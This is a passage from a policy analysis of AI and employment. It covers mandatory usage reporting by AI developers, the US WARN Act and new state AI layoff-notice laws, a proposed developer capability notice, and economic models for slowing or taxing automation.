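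Employers and developers have commercial objections too. A company's requests might reveal a product it hasn't announced, and Anthropic treats that kind of disclosure as a harm to prevent. Detailed usage figures would also show rivals which industries a developer was winning and how fast its sales were growing.

These are good reasons not to publish records for individual employers, but they don't rule out giving those records to a statistical agency. The Bureau of Labor Statistics already collects confidential payroll data from businesses and publishes only totals. It could match AI use to employment under the same rules, combining small groups and delaying publication of the most sensitive figures. The agency would need to know how much each employer used AI and for what broad kind of task, but it wouldn't need the text of anybody's conversation.

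### Mandatory reporting by developers

In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic endorsed requiring AI labs, including itself, and other firms to report on "deployment patterns and workforce effects". It suggested easily observed measures, such as how many people use AI, how intensively they use it, and how productive workers are at different levels of adoption. It also proposed a small government unit to track the effects by sector and warn when policy needs to respond. Anthropic acknowledged that one company's data "cannot tell the whole story". The proposal doesn't specify how often developers would report, which developers it would cover, or what would happen if they refused.

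A workable rule for developers could include the items below. Reporting by employers raises separate questions, which belong with the law on layoff notices.

| What the developer would report | What it would help to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of use in each channel, including sales through cloud companies | Whether automation is rising overall | Rivals could infer sales |
| Use by occupation, with a correction for the mix of users | Which workers are most exposed | The correction is incomplete |
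| Automated share, under a common definition | How developers compare | Products differ, and models mislabel some use |
| Use by employer, for the statistical agency only | Whether heavy users of AI hire less | Customers' confidentiality |
| A sample of labels for outside checking | How often the classifier is wrong | Users' privacy |

Anthropic could publish the first three items now. A law requiring developers to publish them would also cover its competitors, whereas disclosure by one developer leaves out most of the market and may give its rivals useful information. The law would also stop developers from ending publication when the results became embarrassing. A legislature could exempt companies below a certain revenue to spare them the expense.

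Mandatory figures, however, would give developers a reason to classify doubtful cases as augmentation if a high automated share led to bad publicity or a special tax. Anthropic's labels already leave room for this, since a user correcting Claude's work could be labeled as a feedback loop, which counts as automation, or as task iteration, which counts as augmentation. A regulator would therefore have to write the definitions and have someone outside the company check a sample of the labels.

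Reporting by developers would also miss models that employers run on their own computers. Once a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can download and run the model, and the developer can't see how they use it. An employer that wanted to hide its AI use from the statistics could switch to such a model. To estimate how much use the developers' reports leave out, a statistical agency would still have to survey employers and workers.

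## Layoff notice laws and how far they apply to AI developers

Since 1989, the US Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act has required larger employers to give 60 days' notice of plant closings and mass layoffs. AI developers must obey it when they lay off their own staff, but it gives them no duty to people who lose work at a customer's business. The Act is still the nearest legal model for a duty to warn workers, and several states have begun using it to find out how many layoffs AI causes.

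### What the WARN Act requires

The WARN Act covers private employers with at least 100 employees, not counting part-timers and recent hires. According to *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act*, a Congressional Research Service guide for members of Congress, these employers must give notice before a closing in which at least 50 people lose their jobs, and before any layoff of 500 or more at one site. A layoff of 50 to 499 people requires notice only if they make up at least a third of the site's staff.

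The one-third rule matters for AI because software often takes over some of a workplace's tasks and leaves the rest. Suppose an insurer with 400 employees at one site replaces 120 of them with an AI system. That is 30 percent of the staff, so the insurer doesn't have to warn anyone. If it replaces 140, or 35 percent, it must give notice. It could avoid this by cutting 70 people in January and 70 in June, because the act combines layoffs only when they happen within 90 days of each other and the employer can't show that they had separate causes.

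The employer must send written notice to each affected worker or to the workers' union, to the head of the local government, and to the state office that helps displaced workers. That office can send people to the workplace to explain training and job-search services while the workers are still there. Contractors paid by another company have no right to notice, and neither do people who would have applied for a job that no longer exists.

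An employer can give less than 60 days' notice after a natural disaster, or if it could not reasonably have foreseen the events behind the layoff, such as the sudden loss of a major client. A struggling company that may have to close can also delay notice while it looks for money or new business, if it believes in good faith that the news would scare off the lenders or customers it needs. An employer that spends months preparing to replace staff with AI would find it hard to use any of these exceptions, but a translation agency whose biggest client suddenly switched to AI might qualify for the one covering unforeseeable events.

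No agency enforces the act, so workers, unions and local governments have to sue in federal court. The court can't stop the layoff, but it can award each worker back pay and benefits for up to 60 days, minus any notice the employer gave. The employer may also owe a fine of $500 a day, which it can avoid by paying the workers in full within three weeks. GAO's *The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (2003), a review by Congress's audit agency, found that most appeals courts that had considered the question counted only working days, about 42 in a 60-day period, while one counted all 60. For someone who earns $250 a day, a full award of back pay would be $10,500 under the first method and $15,000 under the second. Either sum is close to what the employer would have paid in wages during the notice period.

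### The moral argument over plant closings

Americans argued for more than a decade about what a closing employer owes its workers before Congress passed the act. In 1979, U.S. Steel announced that it would close two mills in Youngstown, Ohio, that employed about 3,500 people. The steelworkers sued to keep the mills open, saying they had relied on managers' promise to keep them running as long as they were profitable. They also argued that a town that had depended on steel for generations had acquired something like a property right in the industry. In *Local 1330 v. U.S. Steel* (1980), a federal appeals court expressed sympathy but rejected both claims. It accepted that the mills had not been profitable, and it found no law recognizing such a property right.

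Supporters of a notice law asked for much less than the steelworkers had. They accepted that a company could close a plant and argued only that it should tell people first. Workers buy houses and learn specialized skills expecting their jobs to last, and they can't see the company's accounts. Management usually knows about a closing well in advance, and telling the staff is a small burden compared with what a family can lose by finding out on the last day.

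Opponents replied that notice is a benefit like a pension. The economist Richard McKenzie argued that workers who valued such protection could bargain for it and accept somewhat lower wages in return. Employers also warned that notice could destroy a business that might have survived, because customers, lenders and the best employees would leave as soon as they heard. The exception for struggling companies is a response to that concern.

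Members of Congress introduced the first federal notice bill in 1973. GAO's *Plant Closings* (1987) surveyed 2,600 businesses about the closings and permanent layoffs of 1983 and 1984, in which 1.3 million people lost their jobs. It found that workers had received only limited notice. In May 1988, President Reagan vetoed a trade bill partly because it required notice. He agreed that employers should warn their workers but objected to a federal mandate. Congress passed the requirement separately that summer, and it became law without his signature.

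The compromise fits Mill's views on competition and warnings, since employers stayed free to eliminate jobs but had to tell workers first.

### How often employers give notice

Most large layoffs fall outside the act. GAO counted 8,350 mass layoffs and plant closings in 2001 and found that 24 percent appeared to require notice. The act covered 82 percent of the closings but 13 percent of the layoffs at sites that stayed open. The one-third rule alone excluded layoffs that affected about 415,000 workers, compared with about 661,000 workers affected by all the covered events.

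Employers then gave notice in 717 of the 1,974 covered events, or 36 percent. Some of the other employers paid workers for the missing weeks or offered them severance in exchange for signing away their right to notice, and the act forbids neither practice. The workers receive money, but the state often learns of the layoff too late to help them before they leave. About two thirds of the notices states received arrived at least 60 days ahead, and the average notice was 49 days.

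The 36 percent figure may be too low. The Bureau of Labor Statistics produced it by matching layoffs with the notices that states had on file, and it may have missed some matches. Employers filed 5,349 notices that year, far more than the number of covered layoffs. GAO took the surplus as a sign that many employers give notice when they don't have to, but some of the unmatched notices may have been for covered layoffs.

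Employers' fears about giving notice seem exaggerated. GAO interviewed 23 employers that had given notice. Some employees had resigned early at 17 of them, but only two employers called this a hardship, and two had experienced sabotage.

### Whether notice helps workers

Losing a job can lower a worker's earnings for years. *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets* (2023) compared Swedish workers who had lost their jobs with similar workers who had not. After one year, the displaced workers earned 24 percent less, and 13 percent of them had no earnings, compared with 3 percent of the others. After ten years, the displaced workers still earned 8 percent less.

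*Duration Dependence and Heterogeneity* (Bhagia, 2023) used a US government survey to study 4,175 people who lost full-time jobs between the mid-1990s and 2020. It compared workers who had more than two months' notice with those who had one to two months, weighting the two groups to match in age, education, occupation, pay and other characteristics. In the short-notice group, 14.7 percent moved to a new job without any unemployment, and longer notice raised that chance by about 8 percentage points. Within twelve weeks, 57 percent of the long-notice group had found work, compared with 49 percent of the short-notice group, but the gap had closed by week 48.

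Longer notice therefore seems to help people who would have found work fairly soon anyway, but to do little for those who have the most trouble finding it. Bhagia's comparison could be misleading if employers that give long notice differ from others in ways the survey doesn't record. The sample also includes only workers with stable jobs and health insurance, which leaves out many of the people for whom a gap in pay is hardest.

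Swedish collective agreements provide a cleaner test. Many give white-collar staff with ten years' service an extra six months of notice once they turn 55. Workers laid off a month after that birthday are otherwise much like those laid off a month before it, so a sudden jump in outcomes at 55 is probably due to the longer notice. Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues (2024), in *Mandatory notice and layoff, job search, and efficiency*, looked for such jumps among workers aged 52 to 58 who lost their jobs between 2005 and 2016.

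Workers just over 55 received about 2.6 months more notice than those just under 55, who received 6.7 months. The older workers also received about half a month's pay more in severance, because some employers paid staff to accept a shorter notice period. They spent less time out of work and moved to better-paid jobs. An additional month of notice raised later wages by 1.7 percent and did not delay the next job. Severance alone lengthened the time out of work and did not affect later wages, so the money some US employers offer in place of notice is a poor substitute for it.

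This is probably because people search more effectively while they still have a job. Cederlöf and colleagues estimate that the return to a job search is 12 to 25 percent higher for an employed person, who can wait for a better offer.

Notice also has costs. Workers' productivity fell by roughly a third once they knew they were leaving, and some firms kept staff longer than was efficient. The longer notice produced gains worth about 1.2 months of a worker's earnings and costs of about 0.9 months, for a net gain of 0.3 months.

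Neither study compares notice with no notice, and both measure how well one worker does relative to others in the same labor market. If a 55-year-old accountant with long notice takes a vacancy that a 54-year-old with short notice would otherwise have filled, that counts as a gain in the study even though total employment hasn't changed. This would matter much more if AI reduced the number of accounting jobs everywhere. Early notice would then be less useful for finding another accounting job, though it would still help people decide to leave the field.

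### New questions about AI in layoff notices

New York became the first state to add AI to its layoff notices in 2025, when its labor department began asking employers whether AI had contributed to the cuts. California and Connecticut passed laws on the subject in 2026, and a bill in Congress would go further.

| Measure | What employers must disclose | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
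| New York's notice form | Whether the layoffs are related to AI | In use since 2025 |
| California's SB 951 | Jobs and tasks that AI will replace, and the type of AI | Signed September 30, 2026, not yet in force |
| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 | Whether the cuts are connected to AI or other new technology | In force since October 2026 |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Quarterly numbers of people laid off, hired or retrained because of AI | Pending in Congress |

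California requires the most detail of the three states. SB 951 applies when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff, closing or relocation "in whole or in substantial part". According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), the employer must put the words "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top of the notice. The notice must also give the number of people losing their jobs to automation, their occupations and locations, the tasks the technology will take over, and the type of system. The state will publish a summary every quarter.

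California's existing notice law also covers more layoffs than the federal act. It applies when a workplace that has employed at least 75 people lays off 50 or more within 30 days, regardless of what share of the staff they are. The insurer that replaced 120 of its 400 employees would have to give notice in California. SB 951 does not change these thresholds, and *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, from the employment law firm Littler, notes that the 60-day notice period and the penalties also stay the same.

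Earlier drafts would have required much more of employers. CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) describes versions that required 90 days' notice for layoffs of 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, and that gave displaced workers at larger employers the first chance at other openings. Employers would also have had to tell the state when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. According to a California Legislature analysis, one version would have required this hiring notice to name the company that developed, sold or leased the AI, so the state could have traced lost openings to particular developers.

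The legislature dropped all of these provisions. Instead, the state labor department must report on AI and hiring by January 1, 2028, and the report may recommend a hiring notice. Until then, California's notices will not cover the change with the strongest evidence, the decline in hiring of young workers in occupations exposed to AI. The governor ordered a separate review of the state's whole notice law in May, and it was due in late November, according to the California Employers Association (2026).

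Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the state's labor federation sponsored SB 951 and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, citing compliance costs and possible penalties. The law sets no starting date, so under California's usual rule it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026) gives July 2027, but according to Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026), that is the date for SB 947, which was signed the same day and requires a human check on automated firing decisions.

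Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* reports that the federal bill's sponsors, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Mark Warner, cited Amodei's May 2025 prediction as a reason for it. They announced the bill in November 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version in June 2026. Large companies and federal agencies would have to report AI's effects on jobs within 30 days of the end of each quarter, and the Labor Department would publish the results. Reports would arrive after the layoffs, so the bill would help legislators more than the workers who were laid off. It would also put the reporting duty on employers and leave out the developer whose forecast the sponsors cited.

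### Why employers' explanations are unreliable

Giella found that no employer in New York had filed a notice citing AI by December 3, 2026. Employers nationwide cited AI for 142,393 job cuts over the first eleven months of 2026, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoff announcements. That was 21 percent of all the cuts the firm counted, and more than two and a half times the 54,694 it had attributed to AI by the same point in 2025.

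Challenger counts the cuts companies announce, including ones they haven't made yet, while New York counts legal filings, which are required only for large layoffs. But that size threshold is unlikely to explain New York's total of zero. New York has about 6 percent of US jobs, so its proportional share of Challenger's figure would be around 8,500 cuts. In 2001, 9 percent of all large layoffs and closings were covered by the notice law and had a matching notice. If New York received notices for the same share of those 8,500 cuts, they would cover more than 700 people. At least some employers are giving investors and journalists one reason for a layoff and giving the state another, or none.

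Employers have reasons both to overstate and to understate AI's role in layoffs. A company that tells investors it is replacing staff with AI sounds modern and efficient, and it may avoid admitting that it hired too many people or that its sales are falling. Steven Horsford, a sponsor of the House bill, thinks many companies use AI "as cover" (Office of Congressman Steven Horsford, *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs*, 2026). Saying the same thing in a state filing could anger employees, start a dispute with a union, or raise the company's taxes if the legislature ever taxes automation, so it is safer to leave the question about AI blank. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory.

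Even an honest employer may not know how much AI contributed to its layoffs. Suppose a company employs 1,000 people to answer customers' questions. A fall in sales alone would reduce the number it needs to 800, and a new chatbot that handles a tenth of the questions would alone reduce it to 900. Together they reduce it to 720, so the company lays off 280 people. AI accounts for 80 of those layoffs if the company counts the fall in sales first, and 100 if it counts the chatbot first. SB 951 doesn't define "substantial", so a lawyer could argue for or against calling this a technology displacement.

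Some layoffs are related to AI even though no AI system takes over the work. For example, a company might lay off its recruiters to help pay for data centers. It could truthfully tell investors that AI was the reason, but SB 951 would not apply because AI isn't "replacing or automating" the recruiters' jobs.

California's questions are better than New York's because someone can check the answers. If an employer writes that software will take over invoice processing, an inspector can visit six months later and see who or what processes the invoices. But an employer has to answer California's questions only if it concedes that AI was a substantial cause. The law would work better if every employer that filed a notice had to state which tasks the departing workers did and who or what would do them next. The state could then decide which layoffs to attribute to AI, and employers would have less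 to gain from choosing a convenient reason. Usage data from developers, matched confidentially to employers' payrolls, could help catch false answers.

Neither New York's zero nor Challenger's 142,393 is therefore a good estimate of how many jobs AI has eliminated. Even the higher number, about 13,000 a month, is small compared with the roughly 1.8 million people US employers laid off or discharged each month in 2019, a year of low unemployment.

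### Why a developer can't give the same kind of notice

An employer that decides to close an office knows who works there and when it will close. It can notify each worker, and the notice is almost certain to be right because the employer makes the decision itself. A developer about to release a model may know that the model can do most of a paralegal's tasks, but not which law firms will buy it, when, or whether they will then lay anyone off.

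In the Swedish study, Cederlöf and colleagues model a relationship between two parties that has gone bad when only one of them knows it. Suppose an employer would gain $3,000 by keeping quiet, and the worker would lose $5,000 by not starting a job search. Silence leaves the two of them $2,000 worse off in total, but without a law the employer stays silent because it ignores the worker's loss. A mandate makes the employer either tell the worker or pay the $5,000, so it tells, because the payment is more than it would gain from silence. If silence were worth $7,000 to the employer, it would pay the $5,000 and keep quiet, and the two would be $2,000 better off in total than if it had told the worker. The option to pay therefore keeps the mandate from forcing disclosure when disclosure would do more harm than good.

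Like the employer in this model, an AI developer has private knowledge. The employer's mandate stays efficient because the employer can pay workers to accept less notice. A developer can't do this because it has no relationship with the people at risk and no list of their names. If a law required developers to give notice, legislators would have to decide for themselves when the benefits of disclosure outweigh its drawbacks.

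The lack of a relationship between AI developers and the workers they displace also weakens the main objection to the WARN Act. McKenzie suggested that workers could bargain with their employer for notice, but a paralegal can't bargain with OpenAI, so the market can hardly provide any notice in that case. In Sweden, workers over 55 received much more notice because collective agreements required it, which suggests that individual bargaining had not provided enough even where workers could negotiate with their employer.

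A developer's notice is therefore more necessary than an employer's in one respect, but otherwise much less precise. It would have to be a different kind of document, intended mainly for institutions that can use uncertain information.

### What a capability notice could contain

A developer could warn people about a capability instead of a layoff. It would notify state and federal labor agencies when an unreleased model passes a set level on tests of an occupation's main tasks, and later notify the unions, employers' associations and colleges in that field. The notice would describe the tasks, the error rate, the likely price, the planned release date, and how much checking and extra software the model needs before an employer could rely on it. It wouldn't have to predict the number of layoffs.

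The agencies would need to choose the occupations and the tests, because developers mostly test the skills they expect to sell. A general-purpose model may be good at other work that nobody at the company thought to test.

Medical coders, who turn doctors' notes into the codes that hospitals use for billing, could be one such occupation. Suppose 100,000 people do this work. In January, a developer finds that its next model codes 90 percent of test records as accurately as a certified coder, up from 60 percent for its current model. It plans to release the new model in June. It tells the labor agencies immediately, an outside evaluator repeats the test in February, and the developer publishes the notice in March. Hospitals start buying the model over the summer and make their first layoffs the following January.

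Under the WARN Act alone, coders would learn of a layoff at their hospital in November, and only if it was large enough to require notice. The developer's notice would reach them eight months earlier. It would also reach students before they enrolled in a coding course that fall, which an employer's notice could not do.

The difficulty is that the layoffs might never happen. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that hospitals will cut 20,000 coders within two years and a 70 percent chance that they will cut none. In Sweden, 2.6 extra months of notice produced gains worth 1.2 months' earnings, but those workers knew they would lose their jobs. A warning of possible layoffs should be worth less, so assume it saves each displaced coder about half a month's pay, or $2,000.

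Suppose also that the notice persuades 2,000 students to choose another course. Each avoids $4,000 in wasted fees if the cuts come, but loses $5,000 in earnings if they don't. In addition, 2,000 working coders leave the field early, and hospitals spend $3,000 to replace each one if the cuts don't come. The outside test costs $1 million. All these figures are invented.

| Effect of the public notice | If the cuts come | If they don't | Average, weighted by probability |
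|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced coders prepare sooner | +$40 million | $0 | +$12 million |
| Students choose other courses | +$8 million | −$10 million | −$4.6 million |
| Working coders leave early | $0 | −$6 million | −$4.2 million |
| Outside testing | −$1 million | −$1 million | −$1 million |
| Total | +$47 million | −$17 million | +$2.2 million |

The notice is barely worthwhile. It breaks even if the cuts have about a 27 percent chance of happening, and at 15 percent it does $7.4 million more harm than good. In the earlier duty-to-warn example, even a 2 percent chance of severe job loss justified publication, but that calculation left out the harm from false alarms. Once that harm is counted, a public notice about a named occupation needs fairly strong evidence.

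Developers could reasonably give labor agencies confidential notice at a much lower probability of job loss than they would need for a public notice, since students and medical coders who haven't heard the forecast can't overreact to it. Officials could use the time to find training places, watch job advertisements for medical coders and ask hospitals about their plans. They would have to keep the notice secret, because news that a model can do medical coding would be valuable to anyone who owned shares in a company that sells coding services, and a rival developer would learn what to build next.

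Public notice could also speed up the losses. Hospital managers would read it too and might freeze hiring in March instead of waiting for the model's release in June. Employers can usually act on such news faster than workers can retrain. A longer gap between notice and release would give workers more time, but it would also delay the release.

Developers might also send too many notices. A company penalized for silence but not for false alarms could issue a warning about every office job with each new model, and it might welcome the publicity. Regulations under the WARN Act prohibit a similar tactic, rolling notices, according to the Congressional Research Service. Without that rule, an employer could always comply by sending its staff a layoff notice every two months. For AI developers, a regulator could require that a test be passed before each notice and publish a record of how often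 employment in the named occupations later fell.

A public capability notice would also affect employers' duties under the WARN Act. A billing company that lost its main hospital client to an AI model might claim it could not have foreseen the loss and so did not owe its staff the full 60 days' notice. If the developer had told the whole industry eight months earlier what the model could do, a court would have good reason to reject that argument.

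## Slowing or staging deployment to give workers time

A warning helps workers only if they have time to act on it. Developers and governments could give them more time through staged deployment, which means releasing a system, or letting its use spread, in steps. AI companies already hold back some models for safety reasons, but doing so to protect jobs would be new. Economists' models suggest that some methods of slowing deployment would work much better than others.

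### Four ways to slow job losses

A developer can delay a model's release. OpenAI did this in 2019, when it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. Anthropic once promised to delay research and development it considered potentially dangerous, but the law firm Cravath (2026) reported in February that Anthropic would no longer commit to doing so alone if it thought it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is no well-known case of a developer delaying a model to protect jobs.

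A developer can also release a model but limit who may use it or how much it may do by itself. Anthropic restricts access to Claude Mythos because of the model's skill at hacking. In June 2026 the US government, citing national security, told Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to Mythos and Claude Fable. Anthropic complied on June 12, days after Fable's broad release, according to Cravath (2026). To protect jobs, a developer could require a person to approve each insurance claim its model processes. No major developer is known to have imposed such a limit for that reason.

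Steering customers away from job cuts is the only one of these measures that a developer says it already uses for workers' sake. Anthropic trains its business customers' staff and gives customers tools to measure how well their employees use AI. It also advises companies to decide in advance how to use the time AI frees up, so that layoffs don't become the default.

Employers can often save a lot of money by ignoring advice of this kind. Suppose an insurer can pay $200,000 a year for AI that does the work of 20 clerks, who together cost $1.2 million a year. Even if the developer gave the AI free to insurers that kept their clerks, this insurer would save $1 million a year by paying for the AI and laying the clerks off. Steering can work only if the clerks have other work to do that is worth at least $1 million a year to the insurer.

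Finally, a government can slow displacement directly, and a few have restricted or taxed automation. India's transport minister has said since 2017 that the country won't allow driverless cars because they would take drivers' jobs. Beraja and Zorzi list milder measures: South Korea reduced its tax credits for investment in automation, Nevada imposed an excise tax on autonomous vehicles, and Geneva's parliament proposed a tax on automated cashiers. None of these applies to the office work that language models can do.

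### Why speed matters

Suppose AI displaces 10 percent of US workers, about 17 million people, and each of them takes six months to find another job. The increase in the unemployment rate is roughly the percentage of workers displaced per year multiplied by the average length of a job search in years. If the losses are spread over ten years, 1 percent of workers lose their jobs each year, which adds 1 × 0.5, or half a percentage point, to the unemployment rate. If they happen over two years, 5 percent lose their jobs each year, which adds 2.5 points.

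| | Losses over ten years | Losses over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Workers displaced each year | 1% | 5% |
| Added unemployment if searches take six months | 0.5 points | 2.5 points |
| Added unemployment if searches take a year | 1 point | 5 points |

If each job search takes six months, losing the jobs over two years causes the same total time out of work as losing them over ten, because unemployment rises by 2.5 points for two years instead of half a point for ten. Faster job loss therefore does extra damage mainly if it makes each search longer. It probably would, because five times as many displaced workers would compete for vacancies each year, and employers would have little reason to create vacancies five times as fast. Many of these workers would also run out of unemployment insurance, which lasts at most 26 weeks in most states.

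*Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models this crowding as a queue for retraining. Automation follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then leveling off. Displacement peaks at īκ/4 per year, where ī is the share of work that AI eventually takes over and κ is the speed of adoption. If ī is 10 percent and κ is 0.4, the middle four fifths of the change takes about 11 years, and displacement peaks at 1 percent a year. If κ is 2, the same change takes just over two years, and displacement peaks at 5 percent a year.

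Retraining programs in the model have limited capacity. Displaced workers are more likely to give up if the queue is long or if the remaining jobs pay badly, and those who give up never return. Faster adoption therefore raises peak unemployment and permanently shrinks the workforce, even though AI displaces the same number of people in total. It can eventually raise pay for those still working, because fewer people compete for the remaining jobs, so average wages would be a misleading measure of how well the transition went.

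Levy Yeyati concludes that firms adopt AI faster than is best for society. He would expand retraining and then let adoption speed up, instead of setting a simple speed limit, because a country that can retrain more people can safely adopt AI faster. The permanent loss of workers in his analysis depends partly on his assumption that people who give up looking for work never return, though in practice some do when hiring improves.

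### Models of gradual automation

Lehr and Restrepo (2024) show in *Optimal Gradualism* that a government may have reason to slow automation down even if it makes everyone better off in the long run. Their model begins with workers who all earn the same. A new technology then becomes able to do some of the jobs, at a cost that falls over time. Pay in those jobs falls to match the cost of the technology, and workers move to other work slowly. Fitting the model to US wages since 1985, Lehr and Restrepo estimate that only 2.7 percent of the workers in disrupted routine jobs left them each year. At that rate, about three quarters would still be in those jobs after ten years.

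A tax on the technology directly raises the pay of workers who compete with it. If a machine does an hour's work for $20, a 10 percent tax raises its price to $22, and those workers can earn $22 too. A small tax also wastes little, because it discourages only the uses that save less than $2 an hour. Banning the machine for a year would also block the uses that save $30 an hour, and would bring in no revenue.

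For routine jobs, Lehr and Restrepo calculate that the best tax would have been 7.5 to 10 percent from 1985 to 1995, followed by a gradual phase-out. Affected workers' welfare fell by 1 to 3 percent without the tax, but would have risen by up to 1 percent with it. They also find that slower technological progress would have produced no overall gain, even without a tax.

This result weakens the case for delaying releases, because holding back a model resembles slower technological progress, while charging employers to use it resembles the tax. Slow movement between jobs is another problem. At a rate of 2.7 percent a year, a one-year pause would give only about one affected worker in 37 time to move, though people might move much faster if they expected their occupation to disappear within two years.

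The model leaves out some of what people fear most about AI. Its workers accept lower pay instead of becoming unemployed, and all of them are eventually better off. Workers may not end up better off if AI can also do the jobs they would move to. Lehr and Restrepo add that payments to the affected workers would be better than a tax if a government could identify those workers cheaply.

Beraja and Zorzi also favor a temporary tax, because displaced workers in their model can't borrow enough to get through the transition. Without a policy, automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years, and the best policy extends this to 22 years. The tax starts at about 5 percent, rises to 7 percent over a decade and falls close to zero by year 25.

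Beraja and Zorzi's 2022 draft estimated the gain from slowing automation at 4 percent, but the published version puts it at 0.20 percent, which is worth $100 a year to someone who spends $50,000. Workers in automated occupations gain 0.80 percent, while other workers lose 0.19 percent and later generations lose 0.08 percent. The policy is still valuable to the workers it is meant to help, since a government that used wage supplements instead would have to give the average affected worker about $20,000 to do as much good.

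Going from 16 years to 22 slows automation by about 27 percent. If AI displaced a tenth of workers in two years, the same proportional slowdown would add nine months, and unemployment would rise by 1.8 points instead of 2.5. But Beraja and Zorzi fitted their model to changes in pay since 1980, so it can't show whether 27 percent would be the right slowdown for a technology that spreads ten times as fast.

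*Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) studies the direction of technology rather than its speed. Suppose one invention would bring owners $14 and cost workers $4, while another would bring owners $2 and workers $4. The first creates more wealth, $10 against $6, so a free market would choose it. A government that could redistribute money easily would choose it too and compensate the workers. A government that can't redistribute may do better to encourage the second. The paper also finds that when workers have bargaining power, firms choose technologies that make them easier to replace, even if those technologies are somewhat less efficient.

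In *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, an article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Korinek suggests lowering taxes on labor, judging publicly funded research partly by its effect on workers, and giving workers' representatives a say in technology decisions. He sees these measures as a way to gain time for larger reforms. Critics doubt that officials could choose well. *AI*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, calls steering "incredibly difficult and risky" and points out that officials who award research grants don't ask how a technology will affect the demand for labor. That effect is often hard to predict, since employers can use the same model to help their staff or to replace them.

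The newer version of *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) adds that steering at first becomes more useful as technology reduces the value of labor, but beyond some point its benefits decline and redistribution becomes the better policy. Paying to preserve jobs makes less sense once machines can produce most of the same output more cheaply.

### Whether organizations already set the pace

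Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on AI's capabilities. If they are right, delaying a release would give workers little extra time. If an insurer needs three years to rewrite its procedures and learn where the software makes mistakes, releasing a better model six months later won't make it keep its clerks much longer.

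The evidence so far fits this view. People use Claude for far fewer tasks than language models could in theory speed up, and McCrory found no significant effect on the labor market as a whole.

But the delay may shrink. An employer's first AI system takes a long time to install because someone has to connect it to the company's records and decide who checks its work. Replacing the model inside that system with a better one can take days. Employers could therefore adopt AI slowly for several years and then cut many jobs soon after a single release. Researchers could check for this by tracking whether employers take less time to put each new model to work.

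As long as employers set the pace of displacement, a policy aimed at them, such as a tax on automated work, will slow it more reliably than one that delays AI releases.

### What Anthropic proposed in June 2026

Anthropic has accepted that governments might have to slow job displacement. In its June 2026 policy framework, it wrote that if disruption exceeded the economy's ability to adapt, it would support "regulations and incentives at the firm level that manage the pace of displacement". It associated this level of disruption with unemployment of about 10 percent and said the rules must apply to everyone in the field. A summary accompanying Amodei's essay adds that voluntary action can't replace a government response that holds companies to the same standard.

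Anthropic says it would support limits on the spread of its own product, which is unusual for a company, but it doesn't say what the limits would be. The measures it lists for 10 percent unemployment, such as longer unemployment insurance and help for hard-hit industries, would support people who had lost their jobs but wouldn't slow the losses. At lower levels of unemployment, it does favor tax credits for companies that retain and redeploy workers, which could slow layoffs somewhat.

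It is also unclear whether "firm" means an employer or a developer. The rule might limit how many jobs an employer could automate in a year, or what a developer could sell. Under Amodei's proposal, the government could block a model only for the safety risks that his tests would cover, not for the jobs it might eliminate.

### Whether a company that slows down alone loses its market

Anthropic wants uniform rules because it thinks a firm that slows down alone "simply cedes the market to those that do not". How true this is depends on the way the firm slows down.

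Delaying a release usually gives workers extra time only until a rival releases comparable technology. If the nearest rival is three months behind, a developer that waits six months gives workers only three extra months, and the rival is the only seller of the more capable technology for the other three. A developer with a two-year lead could wait six months and lose far less. Anthropic applied the same reasoning in its revised safety policy, which ended its commitment to delay unilaterally only for cases where it lacks a significant lead.

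Limits on autonomy would also drive customers away, because an employer that wants AI to finish claims by itself can buy a model that does. A developer may more easily survive restricting access to its models. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the quarter after it cut off foreign users of its strongest models, though it might have earned more otherwise. Restrictions can also damage trust. Cravath reports that French President Emmanuel Macron suggested Europeans would not buy American models if they feared that Washington could cut off access.

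Competition is a much weaker excuse for not helping customers keep their workers than for not slowing deployment. Training a customer's staff or helping the customer find new uses for its employees costs a developer little and may even increase its sales. Anthropic says it already does both.

Employers that hold back alone have a similar problem. In a ten-firm example based on the model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, a firm saves $30 by automating a task. This reduces the ten firms' combined sales by $35, but the firm that automates bears only $3.50 of that loss. A tax of $31.50 per task would make it bear the full $35, so automating would lose the firm money. A monopolist wouldn't need the tax because it would already bear the full loss. The more competitors there are, the less a single firm achieves by holding back, which supports Anthropic's demand for rules that cover everyone.

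### Why a trigger of 10 percent is probably too late

Anthropic would support pacing rules if US unemployment reached 10 percent, 6 points above the November 2026 rate of 4.0 percent. If displaced workers took six months to find new jobs, AI would have to displace 12 percent of workers a year, or more than 20 million people, to cause that rise. In the earlier example, where AI displaces a tenth of all workers in two years, unemployment stays below that level, peaking at 6.5 percent with six-month searches or 9 percent with year-long ones.

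In Levy Yeyati's model, faster AI adoption also makes more people give up looking for work. The official unemployment rate doesn't count them, so it would understate the damage most when AI spread fastest. A severe recession could also set off the trigger, and the government might then restrict a technology that had not caused the problem.

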